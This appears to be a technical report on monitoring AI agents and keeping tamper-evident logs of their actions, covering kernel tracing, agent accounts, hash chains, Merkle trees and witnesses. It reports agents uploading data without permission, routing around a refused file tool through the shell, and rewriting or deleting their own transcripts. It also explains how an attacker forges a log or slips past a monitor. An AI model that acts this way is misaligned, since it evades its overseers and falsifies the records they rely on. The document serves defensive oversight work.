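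A family tree of processes doesn't show the link when an agent writes a file that another program later uses. Suppose the billing agent had written the upload command into a script that the firm's scheduler runs at 02:00. The scheduler would be the parent of the upload, and nothing in the tree would lead back to the agent. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu et al., 2026) addresses this by marking files as well as processes. A process that an agent starts inherits the agent's mark. When a marked process writes to a file, the file gets the mark, and so does another process that reads the file. A parent also gets the mark when a marked child ends. In the example, the mark would pass from the agent to the script and then to the 02:00 job.

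Cui and colleagues tested one prepared chain of events, in which an agent's script wrote and renamed a file that an unrelated program later read. The monitor reconstructed the whole chain in every run, with 30 runs for each combination of two versions and two types of computer. A commercial-style trace of the agent application, made with the monitoring tool Langfuse, ended at the file. The average slowdown ranged from 0.2% to 3.5%, depending on the version and the computer.

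All thirty successes used the same chain, so they show that the method is repeatable but not that it would catch every chain. The marks on files exist only in memory, so a restart before 02:00 would erase the link to the billing agent. The prototype doesn't follow data through network connections or memory-mapped files. It can also mark too much, since a parent process may be marked without having used what its marked child produced. A mark therefore shows only that the agent may have had an influence.

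### Purpose and effect

Kernel events show what a program did but not why. Bühler and colleagues recount a case, disclosed by OpenAI, that resembles the billing upload. An agent already had the correct data on its own machine but uploaded it to a public text-sharing site without permission, to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. In a log of system calls, this would look much like theft, and only the agent's own record could show the reason for the upload.

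The harness's record, by contrast, can miss what a command does once it runs. In another example from Bühler and colleagues, an add-on tells the agent to refresh a cache by running a script. The transcript shows only one command that finished successfully. The system calls show that the script opened the user's private login keys and connected to an outside server.

Requiring the agent to state its purpose in a form that software can check can narrow the gap. *EPISTEME* (2026) requires a declaration of intent with every tool call and compares it with the effects that the harness observes. If the billing agent had declared that it was only checking a file on the machine, the connection to csv-check.example would have contradicted that declaration. Because the harness both collects the declarations and observes the effects, the firm would do better to compare the declarations with its own kernel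 log.

*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's monitoring software, which runs on more than 7,200 machines and handles over 10,000 agent sessions a day. It reads the local files of the coding tools Claude Code, Cursor and Cline to recover prompts, reasoning and tool calls. Uber found hundreds of passwords and access keys that staff or agents had exposed outside the company. This is good evidence that knowing the purpose behind an action helps security work, but the vendors' programs write the files, so they are not independent records. Uber's software also reads them only once an hour, so an agent would have time to change a transcript before it is collected.

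Li and colleagues say they decided against a gateway partly because gateways don't work with replies that arrive piece by piece. AgentSight reassembles such replies, so this seems to be an engineering problem rather than a basic limit. A firm that makes its own copy of the model traffic and logs kernel events has records of both the purpose and the effect of the agent's actions that the agent's vendor didn't produce.

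### Who ran the command

The sample log shows the account name dana, but Dana didn't type the command. If Dana, a scheduled script and the agent each ran the same command under that account, the records could look identical except for their context.

| Evidence | Dana typed it | A scheduled script ran it | The agent ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | Same | Same | Same |
| Parent processes | Terminal program, shell | Scheduler, shell | Harness, shell |
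| Command appears in a model reply just before | No | No | Yes |
| Account, if all share one | dana | dana | dana |
| Account, if each has its own | dana | billing-jobs | billing-agent |

The parent processes usually show whether the agent or a person ran a command. However, some agents run inside a code editor, which may start both the agent's commands and the ones a person types. Some harnesses also let the user run a command directly from the agent's window, so the harness is the parent of a command the model didn't issue. In both cases, a copy of the model traffic helps, because a command the agent ran should appear in one of the model's replies.

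Behaviour alone is a poor guide to whether a program is an AI agent. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built pairs of programs with identical behaviour. In each pair, one program fetched its instructions from an AI model, and its "behavioural twin" contacted an ordinary web service. They ran 12 artificial agents, nine harmless workloads and three other AI components five times each on one Windows workstation. Two simple rules, based on whether a program had a network connection and started a shell, wrongly flagged every twin as an agent. Their own detector, which also checked which service the program contacted, flagged no twins and found every agent in most runs.

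The detector can miss activity because it scans the machine only once an hour. When an AI provider shares its network addresses with other sites, the detector has to rely on the provider's name, which Windows keeps for only one to five minutes. It found an intermittently active agent in about one scan in three. Timing matters less for a monitor that runs continuously and saves the site's name with each connection. The test was small. A rule that used the timing of model replies might do better than the two that Canale and Soulis tried.

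A separate account for the agent is simpler and more reliable. The firm creates an account called billing-agent, runs the harness under it, and gives it access only to the files it needs. Every process the agent starts would then normally carry that name, including those started by a test script. Limiting billing-agent to a sample of customers.csv would also have meant that the upload exposed only the sample.

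Microsoft has been building separate identities for agents into Windows. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a preview, off by default, in which each agent gets its own account and desktop. One stated goal is that people can always distinguish an agent's actions from the user's. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) also announced an agent identifier, distinct from the user's, for auditing. On Linux, a firm can already create an ordinary account for an agent.

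Even with separate accounts, it can be unclear whether a person or an agent acted. If Dana can sign in as billing-agent, Dana can do something and blame the agent. If the agent finds Dana's password in a settings file, it can act as Dana. Several agents under one account are hard to tell apart, so the firm should give each agent its own account or log the harness's session number with each process. The account also doesn't show who asked for the work, so the firm needs the session's prompt and a record of who started the session.

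### Where to put the monitor

A monitor can run in the agent's own account, in the kernel of the agent's machine, or outside a virtual machine that contains the agent. Monitors further from the agent are harder for it to interfere with but can usually provide less detail.

| Placement | What it can record | What it usually misses | Who could interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the agent's account | Prompts, tool calls, results | What the started programs did | The agent, its user, the harness's vendor |
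| In the kernel | Processes, files, connections; with hooks in encryption libraries, model traffic | The purpose, without model traffic; activity inside a virtual machine | Anyone with administrator rights on the machine, the monitor's supplier |
| Outside the virtual machine | Traffic in and out, changes to the virtual disk | Which program acted, and on whose behalf | Administrators of the host; the agent only if it escapes |

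Pirch and colleagues found that all four personal agents they tested enforced file access rules at the same privilege level at which they processed untrusted input. A monitor that runs under the agent's account has the same problem, because text that misleads the agent can cause it to tamper with the monitor.

A kernel monitor is much better protected as long as the agent lacks administrator rights. An agent with those rights can interfere with any monitor on its own machine. Cui and colleagues assume the agent doesn't have them. For most firms, refusing agents administrator rights is more useful than buying a more sophisticated monitor.

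Some agents need administrator rights, for example to install system software. The firm can run such an agent in a virtual machine and record its traffic from outside. The virtual machine doesn't protect records kept inside it. AgentSpy's recorders, for example, run alongside the agent and copy the logs out only after the run, so an agent that gained full control of the virtual machine could reach the logs first. A sensible arrangement combines a detailed recorder inside the virtual machine, which sends each event to another machine at once, with a simpler recorder outside it.

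No monitor placement helps when the vendor hosts the whole agent, and Canale and Soulis leave such agents out of their study. A customer that runs Claude Code's cloud sessions on its own machines can install a monitor there. Microsoft offers cloud PCs for agents, and a company can manage and audit these PCs like its own computers. The company controls more of the record than it would with a fully hosted agent, but Microsoft still runs the hardware.

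Buying a monitor also means trusting its supplier. If the billing firm uses Claude Code and monitors it with Defender, Anthropic cannot edit the log but Microsoft could. That is good enough for most disputes with Anthropic. Defender is less satisfactory for monitoring GitHub Copilot CLI, because Microsoft owns GitHub and so supplies both the agent and the monitor. A firm that uses Copilot CLI could choose another company's monitor, or an open-source recorder whose code it can inspect and whose data stays on its own servers.

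### Employee privacy

Endpoint monitoring of agents can easily become monitoring of staff. If an agent runs under an employee's account and the firm logs everything under that account, the log will include the employee's working hours, private browsing and mistyped commands. Copies of model traffic may reveal more, since people tell agents about deadlines, colleagues and sometimes their health.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers such records because they relate to identifiable people. An employer needs a legal basis for the monitoring. This is often its legitimate interest in security, because employees depend on their employer and can rarely consent freely. The employer has to tell staff what it records and why, collect only what that purpose requires, protect the records and delete them when it no longer needs them. Employees can generally ask to see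 data about themselves. The employer must assess the risks before it starts any monitoring that is likely to pose a high risk to employees' rights, as systematic monitoring of staff often does. If an outside company processes the logs for the employer, the employer also needs a contract that limits what the company does with them. National law can add further requirements. In Germany, for example, works councils have a say in technology that can monitor employees' conduct.

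Separate accounts make these duties easier to meet. The firm can record everything under billing-agent and nothing extra under dana, much as Bühler and colleagues limited their system-call log to the agent's account and its processes. Prompts still need protection because people write them. The firm could store them apart from the process events, encrypt them, and require two people to approve opening them after an incident.

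Canale and Soulis collect even less. Their detector never reads content, and when it finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice and records the user's acknowledgement. This works well for finding out which agents staff use. It would not have helped the billing firm much in week six, because it would have shown that an agent was on the machine but not that it had uploaded customers.csv.

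The firm therefore has to keep some detailed events for longer than a complaint usually takes to arrive. It could keep process, file and connection events from the agent's account for six months and delete prompts after two months, unless an investigation needs them. Command lines need the same caution as prompts because they can contain passwords and customers' names.

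## Tamper-evident logs and what they prove

A firm that keeps six months of endpoint events on its own server can look up an upload when a customer complains about it. But whoever administers that server could have deleted the record, and the customer's lawyer couldn't tell. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable but doesn't prevent them.

"Tamper-proof" is a stronger claim than "tamper-evident". It means that nobody can alter the log, and few systems justify that claim. Microsoft's *Hardlog*, the prototype code for a 2022 research paper, uses a separate audit device. The paper's title calls the system tamper-proof, but someone who can take the device can still destroy the log.

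Write-once storage accepts new data but does not overwrite old data. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) points out that no cryptographic method can prevent the deletion of log entries, and that preventing it takes hardware such as a writable CD or a paper printout. Such storage works well against an intruder who arrives over the network, but less well against the owner, who can replace the whole disk with one that holds a different history. If only software enforces the write-once rule, an insider with full privileges and physical access can get around it.

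### Chaining the entries

Hashing a finished transcript and sending the hash to an auditor protects one file. A log that grows all day needs a method that covers each new entry without starting again. In a hash chain, each hash covers both the new entry and the hash before it:

`h_i = H(h_(i-1), e_i)`

Here e_i is entry number i, h_i is its hash, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The first entry has no previous hash, so the program uses a fixed value instead, often a row of zeros. The last hash depends on every entry in the log.

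In a toy version, each entry has a number. H multiplies the previous hash by 10, adds the entry's number, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The table shows a six-entry log of the billing session and the same log after somebody replaced the upload (number 45) with an invented local check (number 16).

| Entry | Number | Original hash | Hash after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Engineer asks for a repair | 12 | 12 | 12 |
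| 2. Agent reads the billing script | 7 | 30 | 30 |
| 3. Script fails on a malformed line | 30 | 39 | 39 |
| 4. Agent uploads customers.csv (rewritten: agent checks the file locally) | 45 (rewritten: 16) | 47 | 18 |
| 5. Agent receives a line number | 9 | 91 | 92 |
| 6. Agent corrects the script | 21 | 58 | 68 |

If the falsifier changes entry 4 but leaves the stored hashes alone, anyone who checks the log will compute 18 where the log has 47. If the falsifier corrects that hash, the hash for entry 5 is wrong, because it should now be 92 instead of 91. But the falsifier can correct every remaining hash too, since the calculation needs no secret and a computer does it quickly. The log is then consistent and ends in 68.

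An outsider can detect this only if someone other than the owner has kept an earlier hash. The original final hash, 58, would be enough, as would 47 or 91. The hash 39 would not help, because it covers only the entries before the upload.

### Signatures and keys that expire

The firm can sign the latest hash before giving it to an auditor. If the auditor holds a signed hash of 58, and the firm later produces a log whose final hash is 68, the firm can't easily claim that the auditor made up the 58. But an intruder who finds the signing key on the logging machine can sign a new final hash in the firm's name.

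Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee addressed this problem in 1997 with a property called forward integrity: an intruder who takes over a machine should be unable to alter the entries from before the takeover without detection. Bellare and Yee (2001), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, developed the keys that make this possible. Schneier and Kelsey combined such keys with a hash chain:

1. The logging machine agrees on a starting key with a trusted machine elsewhere.
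2. For each entry, it extends the hash chain and uses the current key to compute a check value over the new hash. Only somebody with that key can compute the value.
3. It replaces the key with the key's own hash and erases the old one.

An intruder who takes over the machine at 14:20 finds only the 14:20 key. Nobody can run the hash backwards to get the 14:05 key, so the intruder can't compute a valid check value for a rewritten upload entry. The trusted machine still has the starting key, so it can compute all the others and check the whole log.

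These keys don't protect entries written after the takeover, because the intruder then controls what the machine logs. They also don't protect outsiders against tampering by the firm, which could keep a copy of the starting key.

*A New Approach to Secure Logging* (Ma and Tsudik, 2008) identifies two further weaknesses. An intruder can delete the most recent entries, and the remainder looks like a valid log that stopped earlier. The intruder can also rewrite older entries and their hashes without correcting their check values, then use the current key to make a valid check value for the last entry. A checker who tests only that last value will accept the log. Ma and Tsudik's remedy merges all the signatures into one running signature and erases the separate ones. An intruder would need an earlier version of the running signature to cut off the end of the log, but the machine has already overwritten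 it.

### Merkle trees

A customer's lawyer may need to see only the upload entry, and the firm may not want to hand over everything else its agents did that month. With a hash chain, the firm would have to supply something for every later entry so that the lawyer could recompute the final hash. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing pairs of those hashes, until one hash, the root, covers the whole log. With eight entries, the tree looks like this:

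```
                      root
               /                \
          H1-4                    H5-8
         /    \                  /    \
      H1-2    H3-4            H5-6    H7-8
      /  \    /  \            /  \    /  \
     1    2  3    4          5    6  7    8
```

To prove that entry 4 belongs to the log, the firm gives the lawyer the entry, the hash of entry 3, and the hashes H1-2 and H5-8. The lawyer hashes entry 4 and combines the result with the hash of entry 3 to get H3-4. Combining H3-4 with H1-2 gives H1-4, and combining H1-4 with H5-8 gives the root. If this root matches the one an outsider kept, entry 4 was in the log when the outsider received the root. The proof does not show the lawyer the contents of the other seven entries.

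Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries has 20 levels of pairing, so the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. With a hash chain, the same proof would contain about half a million hashes on average, or roughly 17 MB.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, built a log server on this principle and tested it with 80 million entries. A proof for a randomly chosen entry took 3,100 bytes, compared with about 800 MB for a hash chain. The server handled 1,750 entries a second on one processor core, or 10,500 when another machine did the signing. Either rate would be ample for a large company's agents. If Uber's 10,000 agent sessions a day each made 457 tool calls, the number per session that Khan and Kumar K S found elsewhere, they would produce about 53 entries a second.

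Crosby and Wallach also showed how to prove to an auditor that a log has only grown, without the auditor having to read any entries. Suppose the auditor received the root, H1-4, when the log had four entries, and it now has eight. The firm supplies H5-8, and the auditor combines it with the old root. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. Other log sizes can require more hashes, but the proof for a log of a million entries never needs more than about 40.

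A Merkle tree also makes it easier to delete old data. The firm can erase a prompt after two months and keep only its hash, and proofs for all the other entries will still work. Crosby and Wallach extended the tree to carry labels. If the firm labelled every outside transfer when it logged it, an auditor could ask for all entries with that label and get a proof that none were omitted. The proof would not reveal a transfer that the firm had failed to label.

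### Checkpoints and witnesses

A checkpoint is a short signed summary of the whole log at one moment, usually the root, the number of entries and the time. A witness is an outside party that keeps checkpoints. The number of entries lets the witness detect if someone has removed entries from the end of the log.

Suppose the billing firm sends a witness a checkpoint every ten minutes, at 14:00, 14:10 and so on. Until 14:10, the firm could rewrite the 14:05 entry without detection. It would have almost ten minutes to rewrite an entry logged just after 14:00. If the firm changed either entry after 14:10, anyone who compared the log with the witness's copy of the checkpoint would find the change.

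Whether a ten-minute interval between checkpoints is short enough depends on who might falsify the log. The firm's managers learn of the upload in week six, so even a daily checkpoint would prevent them from removing the record of it unnoticed. An agent, however, could edit its transcript in its next tool call, a few seconds after the upload. Sending each entry to another machine immediately is a better defence against the agent. Schneier and Kelsey designed their keys for machines that are often offline, and they say the problem they set out to solve doesn't arise when the connection to the other machine is reliable and fast. A firm whose agents run on connected machines may need such keys only to cover network failures.

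Checkpoints also narrow down when an entry was added. If the firm appended "engineer approved the upload" in week six and dated it 14:04, the entry would be missing from every checkpoint before week six. If the 14:10 checkpoint covers an entry but the 14:00 checkpoint doesn't, the entry must have been added between those times.

A dishonest firm might keep two logs, one with the upload for the regulator and one without it for the customer's lawyer. Both would have valid signatures, and as long as the firm extended them separately, both could pass every check that entries had only been added. The regulator and the lawyer would discover this by comparing checkpoints, because two signed checkpoints with the same number of entries but different roots would prove that the firm had kept two histories.

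Certificate Transparency uses the same methods on the web. A certificate authority can issue a certificate for a bank's name to an impostor if it makes a mistake or an intruder takes it over. Certificate Transparency puts certificates into public logs, where the bank can look for any it didn't request. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), from the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, specifies Merkle trees with signed roots, proofs that a certificate is in a log, and proofs that the log has only grown. Anyone can compare roots to find a log that shows different contents to different people.

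Certificate Transparency is good evidence that such logs can work at scale, but some of its success comes from conditions that agents' logs lack. Major browsers reject most certificates that lack proof of logging, so a certificate authority has a strong reason to log them all. Few websites would refuse an agent's upload because the agent's owner hadn't logged it. Certificates are also public, and the bank knows which ones it requested, so it can spot one it didn't. A witness to the billing firm's log sees only a root and a number, so it couldn't recognise a false entry.

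Outsiders also have to use the checkpoints. Crosby and Wallach stress that tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log. Suppose an auditor checks a random tenth of the firm's checkpoints, and each rewrite shows up in only one checkpoint. A firm that rewrote its log 30 times would have about a 4% chance of never being caught, but a firm that rewrote it once, to change the record of a single embarrassing afternoon, would have a 90% chance. The auditor would do better to store every checkpoint, which takes very little space, and compare the relevant ones when a dispute arises.

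### Logs built for agents in 2026

By 2026, many people were applying these methods to AI agents. *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), one of several drafts that their writers posted with the IETF, acknowledges that neither chaining nor signing agents' records is new. Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* (2026) proposes a common format with required fields for the agent's identity, the type of action and the outcome. Each record includes a SHA-256 link to the one before, but signatures are optional. Another IETF draft does not assume that the log service is trustworthy, and has independent witnesses check and countersign the log's checkpoints.

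Products may be further behind. In *Can You Prove Your Log Wasn't Edited?*, arksher looked at how several agent platforms keep logs and found none that could show how anyone would detect an edit. This is weak evidence, because the post doesn't name or count the platforms, and arksher has published a tool that makes edits detectable.

Three designs show the range of tamper-evident logs. halo-record is an open-source package by Brian Kuan, who previously worked at the compliance company Vanta. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a research prototype that records checkpoints on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers copy and extend. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for companies that must satisfy auditors and regulators.

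| | halo-record | Agent Flight Recorder | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Hash chain of tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals; a witness keeps the number of records and the latest hash | Hash chain, a Merkle tree for each batch of actions, and a chain of batch hashes on a blockchain | Hashes of selected messages, approvals and tool calls on a blockchain, singly or in batches |
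| Assumed falsifier | The vendor that runs the agent | An intruder who takes over the agent's machine, or an organisation in a dispute | Anyone who can change records inside the agent's environment, including the agent |
| Measured cost | None published | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per action; projected blockchain fees | None |
| Status | Working software, few users | Prototype, tested mostly on artificial logs | Proposal only |

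halo-record's design is sound if an outsider runs the witness, but its project page claims too much for the chain alone. According to the page, a chain in the owner's hands proves that nobody edited or reordered the entries, although the owner could delete a bad day and rebuild the chain. In *Show HN* (brian_kuan, 2026), the forum thread that announced the package, readers asked why an owner who could delete and rebuild couldn't also edit and rebuild. They were right. In the toy log, the falsifier replaced the upload with an invented entry and simply recomputed the hashes. The page's demonstration, in which a user deletes a line and the report flags it, tests only a falsifier who doesn't recompute anything.

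The choice of witness therefore matters more than the rest of the software. Zorz (2026) notes in *Halo-record* that a witness run by the vendor proves nothing to the vendor's customer. At the end of August, Kuan was still planning a hosted witness service and said the package's users were mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out.

halo-record doesn't store the arguments of a tool call, only a hash and a summary with secrets and personal data removed. It does this by searching for common patterns, so it may miss an unusual password. The billing firm could install it through an adapter for Claude Code. In week six, the firm would still need its transcript to see the full upload command, but it could check the command against the stored hash.

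The Agent Flight Recorder has the best measurements of the three. Each entry has fields for the action the model proposed, the rules that applied, any human approval, what ran and what changed. Other fields cover the documents the agent had read, its software versions, and which agent had delegated the task. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that the full system adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per action, but those figures are totals that include plain logging. Plain logging alone took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the protection and the more detailed format together added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Closing each batch of 100 actions took about 30 milliseconds. For a session of 457 tool calls, all the recording would take less than a fifth of a second.

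The tampering tests are less informative. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited, deleted and reordered entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 artificial actions. The hash chain alone detected nine of the ten edits and deletions, missing only those at the end, and the Merkle trees detected them all. But these tests did not recompute the hashes after each change, as a competent falsifier would. In a further test, a second recorder produced an alternative log with valid hashes. The chain and the trees never detected it, but the blockchain checkpoints did all ten times because, as in the toy log, they relied on a value outside the falsifier's control.

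The prototype's timings on real agents came from just five coding sessions with 38 actions. Its structured fields also made searches much more precise, which is a good reason to use structured logs whether or not they are hashed. A text search for safety checks returned 79 matches, one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant one.

METR found that agents in the Hugging Face attack had tried to alter or delete transcripts, which gave Brömme a direct reason to want records outside the agents' reach. Under the proposal, a company would immediately anchor a high-impact action, such as an outside data transfer, and batch routine messages. Brömme also explains that the order of entries on a blockchain may reflect fees and delays instead of the order of events, so the company needs its own sequence numbers. The reasoning is careful, but the design hasn't been implemented,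 so nobody knows how well it would handle 1,200 agents at once.

### Public blockchains and ordinary witnesses

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work for 100 checkpoints on a test network and estimated the fees. They assumed one action per second and a price of $2,500 for ether, the currency in which users pay Ethereum's fees. A second-layer network is about 3,000 times cheaper because it bundles many users' transactions and settles them on Ethereum.

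| Actions per checkpoint | Time exposed to rewriting | Fees per 100,000 actions, Ethereum | Fees per 100,000 actions, second-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

On a second-layer network with 100 actions per checkpoint, a session of 457 tool calls would cost about one cent, so cost is a poor objection to blockchains unless the firm uses Ethereum directly. A more practical problem is that the prototype closes a batch after a set number of actions, not after a set time. If the billing agent made 40 tool calls and stopped, its entries could go without a checkpoint until the next session. The firm should close batches on a timer as well as by count.

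According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, the main advantage of a blockchain is that parties to a dispute don't need to have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. This would help companies that hadn't agreed on a witness, as OpenAI and Hugging Face probably hadn't in July. The blockchain copy would also survive if the log's owner went out of business, although it would be of little use without the log itself.

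The parties still need to know which checkpoints belong to the official log. Otherwise, the firm could publish checkpoints for two versions of the log under different identities and later reveal whichever suited it. Bindschaedler and colleagues address this by having each recorder publish its blockchain identity elsewhere, for example in a signed statement. An outsider must have that statement before the dispute or be able to show that it is old enough. This requirement removes part of the blockchain's advantage over an ordinary witness.

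An ordinary witness can also demand a proof of growth with every checkpoint, refuse to countersign if the proof fails, and ask questions when a checkpoint is late. The Agent Flight Recorder's blockchain program only stores what it receives, so a firm still needs somebody reliable to watch for delays and check the links between checkpoints, and whoever does this could serve as the witness.

But an ordinary witness might lose its records, close down or help the firm cheat. The usual remedy is several witnesses with different interests, such as the firm's insurer, its outside accountants and a large customer. Schneier and Kelsey suggested having machines record one another's latest hashes, so that a rewritten log would contradict the others. Companies could do the same. transparency.dev's *Hardening witnesses with confidential computing* describes a witness called Buoyant Breeze, which lets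 outsiders check which version of its software can use the signing key. That makes it harder for the operator to cheat, but outsiders have to trust Google's cloud, which holds the key, and GitHub, which publishes the evidence.

Hashes on a public blockchain are permanent, which can create a privacy problem if they cover single events. For example, the decision in an approval record may have only two likely values, yes and no. Someone who knew the rest of the record could hash both versions and see which one matched. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing prevents this.

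Most deployers would do better with two or three ordinary witnesses than with a blockchain, because witnesses can raise an alarm and don't require the company to manage a blockchain account. A blockchain is a reasonable place for an additional copy when a future opponent might be a stranger. Brömme accepts that timestamping services or transparency logs could also work, if the company is clear about whom it must trust.

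### False and missing entries

A tamper-evident log preserves false entries as well as true ones. If the harness had recorded the false entry "checked customers.csv locally" at 14:05, the 14:10 checkpoint would have covered it, and later proofs would show only that nobody had changed it. Similarly, for the transcripts that agents had partly falsified in the Hugging Face case, a checkpoint could have exposed later changes but not a fake tool call that was there from the start.

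halo-record's page describes its witness as a way to prove completeness, but the witness can prove only that no entry disappeared after a checkpoint. It can't detect an action that the recorder never logged. Sequence numbers don't help either, because the recorder numbers only the events it receives. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, and note that an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no trace in the log. If somebody had switched the recorder off from 14:04 to 14:06, the 14:10 checkpoint would still be valid, and so would every proof that followed.

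## How to tell whether a record is complete and true

An auditor who has confirmed the hashes and checkpoints in the billing firm's log still doesn't know whether events are missing or whether the entries are right. A log has integrity if nobody has changed it since the recorder wrote it, and authenticity if it comes from the recorder it names. It is complete if it contains every event it should, and accurate if its entries describe those events correctly. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) borrows a similar distinction from financial auditors, who check separately that the recorded events happened and that the record contains every event.

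A log can have integrity, authenticity and even completeness and still mislead its reader.

| Log of the billing session | What it has | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder wrote it in the harness's name, and nobody edited it afterwards | Integrity | Its events may be invented |
| The harness wrote and signed it, but left out the 14:05 upload | Integrity, authenticity | The upload is missing |
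| The harness wrote and signed an entry for every tool call, but copied the agent's own description, "check customers.csv" | Integrity, authenticity, completeness | The upload looks like a local check |

An entry can be inaccurate without anyone being dishonest. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code stop a background task. Its stop tool reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running, so a record that copied the tool's output exactly would have been wrong.

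Reading a log more carefully may not reveal that an action is missing. Suppose an agent made two permitted uploads on Monday. On Tuesday it made the same two and a forbidden one, which the harness left out of the log. The two logs are identical apart from their dates, so no method of reading them could show which day included the forbidden upload. Zhao uses this argument to prove that a record written only by the audited party can never support a claim that all of that party's actions followed a policy.

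*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well readers detect altered records. The researchers altered 115 records of coding agents' runs, each in one place, by removing, changing or inventing a passage. One AI model recognised 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Another recognised 85% but also flagged 42% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, recognised 37% and flagged 10%. When the researchers gave a coding harness a hash chain and made it omit or invent a passage as it wrote its record, the chain still verified in all 28 runs.

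### The reference monitor

Computer security has a standard for reference monitors that also suits recorders of AI agent activity. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use a protected resource. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson required that no such attempt can bypass the monitor, that the programs it governs cannot interfere with it, and that it is small and simple enough for people to verify.

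A recorder inside the agent's harness falls short of all three. It misses what programs do once the agent has started them, and it may cover only some of the agent's tools. Li and colleagues found that the file tool in Google's Gemini CLI refused to write outside the agent's working folder, while the shell had no such check in the same mode. In all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the file through the shell, and in four of them it did so after the file tool had refused. A recorder attached only to the file tool would have logged the refusals and missed every write.

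The agent can also interfere with such a recorder. In the same experiments, Claude Code and Codex CLI both rewrote their own transcripts when approval prompts were switched off. When Li and colleagues added a forged entry to a saved session and resumed it, all three harnesses passed the entry to the model as a message from the user. Pirch and colleagues tampered with the log files of three of the four personal agents they attacked. Few people could verify a harness with a million lines of code, but the core loop of Nanobot, one of those four agents, has fewer than 6,000 lines and is much easier to verify.

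The recorder is better placed outside the agent's reach, at a point every action must pass through. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor on the host machine that handles all input and output of an isolated agent, so its coverage doesn't depend on which tool the agent uses. According to *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), this kind of mediation is complete "only if the agent has no other way to act", so the monitor can miss actions if the isolation fails.

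A monitor in the kernel is much better than one in the harness, but it can still have gaps. Pirch and colleagues warn that an eBPF monitor attached to one process may miss other processes that the first one starts. It may also miss containers (isolated packages of software), because a background service starts them under a different parent process. They added hooks for both, and in their tests the monitor then covered every combination of agents and containers. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, so a monitor that depends on it doesn't strictly meet Anderson's third requirement.

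### Recording where the action happens

The component that carries out an action is usually the best one to record it. A mail server can log the messages it delivers and a database can log the queries it runs, regardless of what the agent later writes about them.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) applies this idea within the harness. The software that executes each tool call signs a receipt containing hashes of the input and output. The model doesn't have the key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call that never happened. The firm could also compare the receipts with the billing agent's closing message and notice that the message left out the upload. But whoever controls the harness controls the key, so the receipts protect against a mistaken or dishonest agent but not against its vendor.

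Even a well-placed recorder can lose entries when it is busy. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measured this in a system that divides an agent's work among four roles. A planner drafts actions, a policy gate approves or refuses them, an executor runs the approved ones, and an auditor reviews the shared log. The log contained every step when the system handled one action at a time, but it lost a large share of the entries when several programs wrote to it at once.

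| Programs writing at once | Entries lost, original version | Entries lost, corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 0 |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0 |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0 |

The original version also left 12 half-written lines, which the software skipped without warning when it read the ledger. The corrected version makes each program wait its turn, write its entry in one operation, and confirm the entry reached the disk. It prevented losses in all five repetitions at each level, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. These loss rates come from one program on one Windows computer, so the rates for other logs may be much higher or lower. A deployer should test the log with as many agents as will use it, because a test with one agent would have found nothing wrong here.

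Jing also found that searching the ledger became slower as it grew. With 50,000 lines, finding a recent entry took 164 milliseconds and finding the oldest took 676. Reading the file backwards cut these times to 0.83 and 228 milliseconds. A system that makes a few hundred decisions a day would reach 50,000 lines within a month or two. In Jing's design, the gate and executor check the ledger before an action runs, so slow searches delay the agent. An attacker could exploit this by repeatedly presenting very old approvals.

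The firm also has to decide whether the agent may keep acting when the recorder fails altogether. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) observes that completeness is hardest to maintain when a system is under stress, and that several published designs let actions continue when logging fails. The alternative is to block any action the system can't record. That seems right for uploads of customer data, since delaying a repair to the billing script would do little harm. A hospital might reasonably let an agent continue without a record if its work can't wait.

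### Sequence numbers and heartbeats

Numbering the entries reveals some losses. If the billing firm's collector receives entries 41, 42 and 44 from the harness, it can detect that entry 43 is missing. But if the last entry of a session is lost, no later number reveals the gap.

Heartbeats can reveal missing entries or a stopped recorder. A heartbeat is an entry that the recorder sends at regular intervals, even when nothing is happening. It includes the highest entry number used so far. Suppose the recorder sends a heartbeat every 30 seconds. If the 14:06 heartbeat gives 44 as the highest number and the collector has only 43 entries, one is missing. If no heartbeat arrives between 14:04 and 14:06, the recorder has probably stopped or its connection has failed. Another machine should raise the alarm, since a stopped recorder can't report its own failure.

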